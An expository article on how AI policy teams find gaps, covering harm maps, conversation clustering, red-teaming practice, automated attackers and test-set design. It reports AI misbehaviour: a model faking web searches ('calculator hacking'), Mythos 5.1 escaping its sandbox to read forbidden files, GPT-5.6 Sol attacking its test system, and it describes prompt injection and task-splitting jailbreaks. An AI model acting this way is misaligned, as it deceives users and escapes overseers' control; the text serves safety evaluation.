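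The specialists wrote 24 policies using 43 concepts. They took 12 from the taxonomy and added 31 of their own, of which 28 were distinct. All 12 specialists worked at the same company, yet the concepts they added overlapped little, so there were probably many more to add. These results don't show that Apple's real policies lacked 28 concepts they needed, because Lam and colleagues had told the specialists to write from their personal perspective, and nobody checked afterwards which concepts deserved a rule.

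Ten of the policies blocked content, ten added a warning and four suppressed something. Three allowed material that the feature would normally block, such as sexual messages between consenting partners. So in some of the gaps, the model would have been too strict.

### Why a threat should get through

The specialist who wanted to keep threats visible called the policy "Do not block threats". Under this policy, the feature adds a warning to a threatening message but still summarizes it, because recipients need to know about threats for their own safety. If a former partner writes that he is on his way over with a knife and the summary is blocked, the recipient learns only that a message wasn't summarized. They might open it an hour later, or assume it was spam.

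Blocking threats still makes sense for a feature that drafts messages. But a taxonomy that lists "violent content" as a harm doesn't distinguish drafting from summarizing, so a team working category by category could easily apply the same rule to a feature that summarizes messages.

Another policy from the same trial shows how a new rule can open a gap elsewhere. It applies to violent content involving severe family conditions, defined as toxic conditions within a family, and leaves those conditions out of the summary. A threat from a violent husband could match both policies. The other policy is meant to make sure the recipient learns of the danger, but this one could remove the part of the message that explains it. Each is reasonable on its own, and their writers worked in separate sessions. A team that merged the two would have to decide which takes priority.

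### How many gaps the suggestions find

Lam and colleagues tested the suggestion feature by hiding categories and checking whether it could find them again. They took 338 red-team conversations that people had already sorted into 18 categories, removed eight of the categories, and ran the feature on the conversations with the remaining ten. They did this for five random selections, with three runs of each. A single run recovered 40.0% of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. Each run took about a minute and cost 13 cents.

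At that price, a team has good reason to run the feature several times. Three runs would find 78% of the categories if each run had an independent 40% chance of finding each one. The actual figure is a little lower, and the runs kept missing some categories, including adult content and conspiracy theories. Lam and colleagues suspect this was because their prompt asked for harms, and these topics look less harmful than threats or violence. More runs with the same prompt may not help with a category that the prompt steers the model away from.

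The test also used categories that people had already thought of, so it can't measure how well the feature finds harms nobody has named, which is what a policy team most wants from it. Some suggestions that counted as failures to match, such as "Harmful medical advice" and "Workplace misconduct", may have been useful.

### What a recall of 99.2% means

A concept is only useful if the language model can correctly identify the cases that belong to it. To test this, Lam and colleagues picked ten of the specialists' concepts, ran the classifier over all 400 cases for each one, and had a member of the team label 30 cases per concept by hand. Precision was 67.2%, so about a third of the flagged cases didn't belong. Recall was 99.2%, which suggests that the classifier missed almost none of the cases that did.

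A second team member labelled the same cases, and the two people's labels had a kappa of 0.79. The classifier had a kappa of 0.67 with one and 0.73 with the other, so it agreed with them only slightly less than they agreed with each other. People can reasonably disagree about concepts such as "severe family conditions", and some of the apparent errors may be disagreements of this kind.

The recall figure comes from samples with a much higher share of flagged cases than the full set. The classifier flagged an average of 12.5 of the 400 cases per concept, or about 3%. Each 30-case sample included up to 15 flagged cases, and flagged cases made up roughly 40% of the samples. Any match the classifier missed must be among the unflagged cases, and the samples included only a small fraction of those. The rough correction in the table is calculated from the published averages and is not a result that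 Lam and colleagues report.

| Average per concept | 30-case sample | All 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Flagged cases that truly match | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Unflagged cases | 17.5 | 387.5 |
| Matches missed among them | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Recall | 99.2% | about 85% |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply the flagged cases by the precision to get the true matches among them: 12.5 × 0.672 = 8.4.
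2. Work out how many missed matches would give a recall of 99.2%: 8.4 × 0.008 / 0.992 ≈ 0.07 per sample.
3. Scale that up from the 17.5 unflagged cases in the sample to the 387.5 in the full set: 0.07 × 387.5 / 17.5 ≈ 1.5.
4. Recalculate recall: 8.4 / (8.4 + 1.5) ≈ 85%.

Even this figure is very uncertain. The average of 99.2% and the spread that Lam and colleagues report would result if the classifier had missed a single case in the whole test, for example by finding 11 of 12 matches for one concept and every match for the other nine. Treating it as one missed case spread over ten samples, instead of working back from the averaged percentage, gives a recall of about 79%. If the classifier had found that case, the same method would have given 100%.

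A designer exploring a map can tolerate missing one match in seven and reading some irrelevant cases. A team would be less justified in using the same classifier to decide that a harm is too rare to need a rule.

Lam and colleagues also tested whether the "suppress" action worked. A separate language model found the unwanted concept in 72% of the original summaries and in 31% of the summaries steered with five training examples. Some of the steered summaries had new faults. One original summary reported that the Falkland Islands are considered part of Argentina. After training on three examples, the summary was neutral but mentioned only the UK's claim to the islands.

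The trial involved a single employer, had no controlled comparison, and used models from 2024. Current models would probably classify cases better. The tool was built for hundreds of cases, while a live product produces millions, and Lam and colleagues say its classifiers are too imprecise and expensive for that scale.

### Looking for gaps in real conversations

A map of 400 red-team messages can only show gaps in what red teamers thought to write. It is also small enough to miss rare types of request. A type of request has to make up about 0.75% of all requests to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 400 randomly chosen cases. With 100,000 cases, the threshold falls to about 0.003%. Companies have that many conversations in their usage logs, but no one could read them all, and reading them would invade users' privacy.

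*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic. A language model identifies the topic of each conversation, software groups similar topics, and the model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts browse the groups without opening the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, the system put 94% in the right category.

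Clio found patterns that were not visible in any single conversation. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, because they knew testing before the launch couldn't anticipate every risk.

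Most of the problems that Tamkin and colleagues report were breaches of rules Anthropic already had, although they describe the work as a search for "unknown unknowns". The spam network broke the usage policy. Most of the election-related activity that the company removed before the 2024 US elections was ordinary campaigning, which also broke the policy. The account of the computer-use launch says that staff refined their safety measures but doesn't name a harm they discovered. Clio clearly helped Anthropic find violations, but the published examples give much less evidence about whether it found gaps in the policy itself.

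*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that starts from users' reactions. OpenAI had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then judge whether the assistant had done something to cause it. Other steps grouped the diagnoses into themes. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. The method also picked up known differences between models, such as the complaint that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o.

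A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might have approved the code, but the problem became obvious when the user ran the macro and came back to complain.

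Five of Sheahan's seven examples broke the Model Spec, one of them in a minor way. The other two are more useful for finding gaps. In one, the assistant ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to take the next step, when it could have just taken it. Sheahan calls this borderline, since the nearest rule is about redundant text. In the other, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which might have been part of a romance scam. That probably didn't violate the Model Spec, though OpenAI's usage policy covers scams. A policy writer could reasonably ask whether the Model Spec should cover either case in more detail.

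Searching for unhappy users will miss failures that please them. Someone who receives lavish praise for a bad business plan may leave the conversation delighted. The search found the gift-card case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", only because the messages to the other person expressed distress, and the judge took this as a sign that the user was upset.

### Reading the clusters with care

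In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use its system, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) includes the advice given to the researchers on interpreting the results, and much of that advice applies to policy teams.

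The main danger is that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one even where the assistant did nothing wrong. The groups will then make problems look more common and serious than they are. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that nothing is notable. The system's instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's title tends to reflect its worst conversations. For example, ordinary legal guidance may appear under "uncredentialed legal advice", and a policy writer who saw that title might draft a rule against something users found helpful.

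The size of a group isn't a reliable measure of how often something happens either. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and the system assigns each conversation to only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% cover several topics. The accuracy tests in the original Clio paper dealt with what conversations were about, and Anthropic warns against citing them to support judgements about the model's behaviour. So a group is a good reason to investigate further, but a team that wants to know how often something happens should define it and count it separately.

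### Privacy and rare cases

For research, Anthropic discards groups with too few users or conversations because a small group could identify someone, but this also removes rare problems. Outside testers spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data released in the 2026 pilot and failed, though they linked one group to a particular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will make rare patterns harder for outside researchers to see. In the safety investigations that Tamkin and colleagues describe, however, Anthropic switched the minimums off, and a small number of authorized staff could trace results to individual accounts.

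Even without the minimums, Clio wouldn't be suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic has a separate system for that, which summarizes individual interactions and flags possible harms for its Safeguards team.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, argue that discarding small groups doesn't protect privacy well enough on its own. Their method, developed at Google, offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. For any set of possible results E, a private method M must satisfy

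Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding one person's conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. To achieve this, Calliope has a language model extract keywords from each conversation, counts the keywords, adds random noise to the counts, and keeps only keywords whose noisy count passes a threshold. A language model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords.

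In tests, Calliope generally produced better topics than Urania, an earlier private method, especially under strict privacy settings. But stricter settings leave fewer keywords, and in the extreme case there are none, so the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The resulting list may look sensible but contain nothing learned from the conversations, which would make it little more useful to a policy team than a chatbot's guess about how people use chatbots.

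### Finding gaps before release

All these log-based methods need a model that people are already using. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses old conversations to test a new model. Researchers cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated auditors then look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list. After the release, the researchers check whether the list missed anything. The June 2026 study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

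The researchers knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during that period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. When they applied the method retrospectively, it found this "calculator hacking", so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is evidence that the method can find a problem nobody has named, but the evidence comes from a single, fairly common problem that the researchers already knew about.

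The method was much worse at predicting how often the problem would occur in a later model, GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product. Very rare failures are even harder to predict, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

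Some users are missing from the logs. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and the Anthropic pilot also left out business accounts. A policy gap that mainly affects law firms uploading contracts could go unnoticed in both datasets.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often recent OpenAI models misbehaved were typically off by a factor of about three, which is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones. They also used WildChat to expose calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished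 work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so they include few of the long tasks on which an agent might fail in this way.

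## What red teamers do in a working day

Red teamers try things that don't yet appear in users' conversations. The most detailed account of how they do this comes from interviews that Ren and colleagues held with 17 people in China. Some were employees testing their own company's products, and others were contractors testing products for clients. The group also included university researchers, an outside expert in crisis management, and engineers and a product manager who did red teaming on top of their main jobs. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four. They tested products including a therapy chatbot, an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, and a bot that comments on social media posts.

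Ren and colleagues used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so their counts are usually out of 15 interviews, which lasted 46 minutes on average. They left out two people who tested AI in textile factories, because substandard cloth wasn't the kind of harm they wanted to study. The paper was published in November 2025 but doesn't date the interviews, so some of the practices it describes may be much older.

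The interviewees disagreed about what red teaming is. One contractor described it as simulating hackers to find security flaws, while the crisis expert thought it resembled content moderation done in advance. Feffer and Sinha (2024) found the same uncertainty when they surveyed research and industry cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

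Most of the work described in the interviews fits into four steps. Testers form a hypothesis about what could go wrong, design a way to provoke it, run the test and propose a fix. Not every organisation follows all four.

### From the morning's reading to the report

One tester, from a team of 15 at a technology company, described a typical day. It starts with reading about new AI systems and possible threats. The tester then reviews materials, meets colleagues to plan the tests, and sets up a test environment. Next, the team uses generative AI tools to help simulate attacks and watches how the system responds. The tester analyses the results, writes a report, and sends the problems and suggested improvements to the relevant departments.

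Most items on that list are preparation or paperwork, but the tester didn't say how long each one takes, and the attacks may still take up most of the day. If a complaint came in that another company's model misreads slang, a tester working on the feature that summarizes text messages could spend a day testing it with violent messages in slang, sent to a test account so that no real user receives them.

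Testers also need to repeat their attempts, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a message produces a gory summary one time in 20. A single attempt has a 95% chance of missing the fault, but 50 attempts have less than an 8% chance of all missing it. When Microsoft's AI red team checked an image generator for gender bias, it asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. The team generated each scene 50 times and labelled the people by hand.

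That test is one of five case studies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Because team members wrote the paper, it describes their procedure usefully but is weak evidence of how well the procedure works.

### Attacking and repairing

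The tester with the team of 15 was doing part of the blue team's job by suggesting improvements. An engineer on the virtual try-on app mixed the roles even more. Each morning her team divided up the app, and she attacked one part while a colleague attacked another. They then recorded the relevant data and worked out where and how to fix each problem. Some of her tests, such as flooding the app with users or giving it a weak network connection, had little to do with AI.

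Ren and colleagues attribute this merging of roles to limited resources, pressure to work efficiently and the need to keep adapting to new systems. One advantage is that an engineer who has watched a failure happen doesn't need a report to understand it. But people who know how a defence works tend to attack it in the ways its designers expected. A university researcher in the study said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs in the training method and become less creative.

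Microsoft's red team identifies risks but leaves the fixes to product teams, which have the staff and money to make them. This keeps red teamers somewhat separate from the people defending the product, but it also means they depend on others to act on their findings. In several of the Chinese organisations, managers pressed testers to test less aggressively. Microsoft alternated between attacking and repairing its Phi-3 language models over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend such cycles partly because a repair can introduce a new risk.

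Who receives the report also depends on the employer. Two university researchers told Ren and colleagues that they sent findings directly to the models' regulators. Company testers largely avoided doing so and sent their reports to colleagues or clients.

### Choosing what to test

The tester of the social media bot worked from a list of keywords supplied by someone else. Four people divided the list and checked that the bot's comments didn't contain the words. They met to coordinate, but discussed only the keywords they had been given. The crisis expert tested a government chatbot in a similar way, using a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms.

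A keyword list makes it easy to divide the work and know when it is finished. But it misses cruel comments made of ordinary words, and it encourages a team to treat the list as the definition of harm. The tester of the social media bot said the group had no broader goal to discuss.

Contractors agree on their plans with clients. A client knows what the product is for and which failures would be damaging, but may not suggest testing a feature it considers finished. Other testers get hints from developers, who know where the system is fragile. These hints can save days of searching, but they draw attention to weaknesses the developers already suspect and away from what users might do with the product.

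One contractor's company recruited aggressive users, whom it called "high-quality users", and placed them among the professional testers to cause disruption. They probably try things that an employee wouldn't think of, or wouldn't want a manager to see. But people chosen for their skill at breaking a product are unlikely to behave like someone who trusts it. They might never notice that a summary plays down a threat, because they would be concentrating on making the model produce threats.

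A harm taxonomy is broader than any of these and lets a team compare results across products. Ren and colleagues point out that the defenders can read it too. The defenders strengthen the system against the listed categories before testing starts, so the red team finds less there and is under pressure to invent something new. The crisis expert's manager told the testers to use their imagination, assuming that engineers would already have blocked any attack described online.

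That assumption is risky, because a new version of a model can bring back an old fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model that September, describes regression testing against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Regression testing is duller than inventing attacks, but it would catch faults that a team trying only new attacks would miss.

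Experts can also help with the choice, though they bring their own habits. The makers of the therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires. The psychologists' knowledge of how patients respond to a therapist didn't tell them how users would respond to software. Users found the questions confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot asked them, and long questionnaires made some users anxious or resistant, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

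### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's red team first works out how a system could harm someone, given what it can do and where people will use it, and then looks for ways to cause that harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each case down into the system, the person the tester imitates, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In their example, an assistant summarizes a user's email. The tester imitates a scammer, the weakness is that language models often can't tell instructions from data, and the impact is that the user follows a malicious link in the summary. The tester has to find out whether a scammer's email can make the assistant include the link.

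This approach also helps testers rule out some attacks. A small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so testers would gain little by hiding instructions that way. The same model needs more testing if a hospital will use it to summarize patient records than if a novelist will use it for ideas, but a keyword list would be the same for both.

Testers who examine the whole system find faults that have nothing to do with the model. In one case, the red team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Writing prompts alone would not have revealed this. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

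Starting with the harm limits a team to the harms it can imagine. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that real-world effects are often hard to anticipate. New abilities make this harder, since existing safety benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. When Microsoft suspected that a new model might be persuasive enough to defraud people, its red team connected the model to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. Other teams at Microsoft run the standard benchmarks, so the red team can explore cases like this.

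### Whom testers think they are protecting

When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One tester named people who readily believe others and might fall for false information. Another named teenagers whose psychological state the model might affect, and the engineer on the virtual try-on app mentioned only the platform's consumers. Few testers used research on real users to decide what counted as harm. One said he tried to question the model from the user's perspective, but this still relied on his own idea of the user.

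The engineer's answer seems more narrow than vague, and it may be accurate for a shopping app. But "consumers" could include a teenager with an eating disorder who tries on clothes every night, and a tester who hasn't thought of her won't check what the app says about her body. Knowing who might be hurt also helps a team rank its findings. One contractor's company surveyed users and found that older people who received false information from an AI system, such as a false weather or disaster alert, were unlikely to trust it again. That gives a team a reason to rank false alerts near the top.

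Gillespie and colleagues are also concerned about who decides what to test. Early social media companies relied on their own engineers to recognize harmful content and often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. Employees who test AI systems may know the models well but know little about the languages, history or laws of the countries where people use them.

Microsoft requires its testers to write down whom they are imitating, and that person need not be an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone works to obtain it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Their testers have played users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The company was writing guidelines for these tests with psychologists, sociologists and doctors. The guidelines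 set out the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harm to the user by severity. The testers of the therapy chatbot in China had direct contact with some of its users, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up when one showed signs of distress.

### Hopes for automated tools

Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones they had. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed badly or didn't fit their needs. The tester of the social media bot said that people still had to review some content because recognizing harm often takes human thought. A tool that sends messages automatically saves less time if someone has to read all the replies.

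Tools also need examples to work from. One university researcher said that in a field with no data or templates, human experts would have to write the first test cases and principles. Another said that people have to label disturbing material to train the tools meant to spare them from it.

Software did help with a few narrow tasks. A contractor needed a lot of convincing false information to test a model but found little of it online. He had ChatGPT rewrite each good example into several versions, and the rest of his team adopted the method. The red team was smaller than the blue team, but he said it eventually began to lead their joint exercises. A university researcher used optimization algorithms to generate attacks on models whose internal workings he could inspect. In both cases, a person chose the harm and used software to generate more attempts to provoke it.

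Microsoft divides the work in a similar way but automates much more of it. Its red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that stores prompts, rewrites them, runs multi-step attacks and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it enabled a major shift away from fully manual testing. They find LLM judges good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but use human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Microsoft's testers can add whatever PyRIT lacks. That may explain why they rely on it, while the Chinese testers, many of them in small teams, distrusted the tools available to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare PyRIT's findings with those of manual testing, so we can't tell from their account how much it improves the results.

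By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely used automated attackers to test their models. OpenAI uses attacker models to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts in each test come from an attacker that wasn't used to train the model being tested, since that model might otherwise do well only because it had learned to recognize one attacker's style. Other automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI reports the worst case, so a model that faces ten attempts passes only if it resists all ten.

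Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated attacker that imitates a human red teamer seeking help with a cyberattack. The attacker can call the model up to 400 times, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try another route. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Cybersecurity suits this kind of automation because a program can check whether a file has been copied or encrypted. A program can't as easily check whether a reply would make a grieving person feel worse, which is closer to what the testers in China had to judge.

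### Outside testers

Companies also bring in outsiders. According to Gillespie and colleagues, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from trust and safety or cybersecurity. In an earlier project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowd workers, told them to make its chatbot behave badly, and had them judge the replies. More than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. An event like that draws a wide range of people but gives each of them little time to learn how a product works.

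Anthropic still hires crowd workers through outside platforms for adversarial testing, though it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and Mythos gives vetted users more freedom in fields such as biology. Outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and Anthropic considers their results when deciding whether to release a model.

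Anthropic hired specialist firms to attack Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, or nearly 90 an hour. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some written by hand and some automated, and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 requests for harmful or potentially harmful information and got useful answers to two.

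Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that were each harmless and allowed, without telling the model what the requests were for. Six of those sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only with help from a second, weaker model, which Anthropic expects could have done about as well alone.

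Anthropic may be right that these attacks added little danger. But Anthropic both wrote the policy and decided whether the findings counted against it, and a policy applied to one request at a time works poorly for harm spread over several. Anthropic did publish the details, which show a disagreement that an attack success rate alone would have hidden, so readers can judge the decision for themselves.

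Some outside testers check whether a model can help with a dangerous task rather than try to get past its safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the submitted work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. But none of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and teams had trouble with the software. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

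### Testing agents

An agent can send emails, buy things and delete files, so testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. An attacker can also target an agent without talking to it, by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent may read. This is called prompt injection. To test for it, red teamers write documents and websites containing such instructions for the agent to come across while it is doing something else for its user.

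Gray Swan tests agents for both OpenAI and Anthropic using about 1,800 attacks from public competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The products had different safeguards, so these figures don't compare the models alone. Results also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger one on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. This attacker succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in 36 when Anthropic turned on an extra detector for hidden instructions.

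An average success rate doesn't show where the failures are. An earlier version of that attacker succeeded in only 2.05% of its attempts with the detector on. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke into 18, so its successes were concentrated in fewer than half. A red teamer would want to know what those 18 had in common.

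The access rules make such results harder to interpret. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 directly, and none of those attacks worked. Testers see what an ordinary customer would see, which is valuable, but they learn much less about the new model than one would expect from the number of attempts.

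Agents can also cause damage without any attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Designing such a test takes more work than writing a prompt, because the tester has to build both the simulated workplace and the situations that could lead the agent to make a mistake.

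OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a written policy telling the agent when to ask the user for confirmation. The table gives the share of runs with an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorized purchase.

| | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy more than halved the older model's rate but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. Astra's rate of data disclosure rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, although a change that small may be chance. A policy writer could use such a comparison to see whether a rule still has any effect once the model has improved.

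Finally, testers have to keep the agent inside the test environment. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The company has improved the sandboxing for its own automated cyber tests and added a monitor for escapes. It had to drop two tasks that no longer worked in the new set-up.

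OpenAI tested for this problem by giving models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placing a second prize in the surrounding test system, where they weren't allowed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services, so Astra might still overstep its permission elsewhere.

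## Building test sets and deciding what counts as a failure

A red teamer who gets one gory summary knows that the feature can fail. To find out how often it fails, or whether a fix helped, the team needs a test set (a collection of prompts or conversations) and a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked 22 people who build or reuse such sets how they choose both.

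The answers apply best to public test sets from universities. Most of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and all had a computer science background. Most tested models in general, while a company tester usually has a particular product, some knowledge of its users and a written behaviour policy. The interviewees gave little thought to who might be harmed. Company staff may think about this more, although the testers in China were also vague about it. Practical problems such as duplicate prompts and ambiguous answers can arise anywhere.

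### Three ways to build a test set

| Method | Main cost | Source of the definition of harm | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse an existing set | Time to check old labels | The original builders' categories | Repetitive prompts and inherited mistakes |
| Write a new set | Staff time | A taxonomy or policy the builders choose | Prompts that reflect the builders' assumptions |
| Collect real interactions | Finding people or logs, then sorting the results | Categories set beforehand or drawn from the conversations | Uneven coverage and inconsistent sorting |

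Ten of the interviewees reused existing test sets, some because they had few alternatives at the time and others because they wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. A researcher with a new attack can try it on AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests, and see whether it beats older attacks on the same requests. A researcher who reuses a set also accepts its builders' decisions about what is harmful, and makes some of their own. One interviewee mostly picked requests for illegal advice and took fewer about fake celebrity news, which seemed less severe.

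Another interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because they didn't match his understanding of a copyright violation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, reports that HarmBench's test set has 400 requests, so he probably dropped about a quarter of it.

A change like that can alter the result a lot. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a compliance rate of 46% for copyright requests, the highest of any category. If a model complied with 46 of the 100 copyright prompts and 5% of the other 300, its attack success rate would be about 15% on the full set and 5% without the copyright prompts. The interviewee may have been right about the law, but anyone comparing his figure with someone else's would need to know which prompts he had removed.

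People who write a new test set can fit it to the product. One interviewee started by asking what the application was for, since an insurance company's assistant needs different tests from a general chatbot. He used a language model to write prompts on many topics and added human-written ones, which he found more nuanced. For a test set about stigma, his team asked people for examples and read earlier papers. They kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US, so the set could easily miss a stigma that matters in India.

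New prompts may also fail to test the rule they were written for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts that other researchers had written to match prohibitions in AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe even though it had clearly broken the policy only once.

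Four interviewees collected real interactions. One organized competitions to break models, and a single competition produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another ran sessions in Spanish and Basque and chose 22 categories of harm in advance. A third studied users' attempts to "tame" a social chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards. Choosing categories in advance makes results easier to compare but can hide a harm nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can reveal that harm, though another person might sort the same chats differently.

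Raw conversations also need a lot of cleaning. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) removed real user queries that closely resembled earlier ones, which left 368. A manual check reduced these to 322.

Some researchers use software to choose the conversations. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept those whose answers Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated as harmful. This saves a lot of reading, but the set contains only harms that both tools recognize. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, so a set built this way could leave out most requests for fake news.

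### What an attack success rate leaves out

Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged a method by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered, and how varied its prompts were. Attack success rate also appeared in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method, and software picked the most promising one for the judge, but they generated only one answer with the older method. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. The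 number of tries may therefore explain most of the gap between the two methods.

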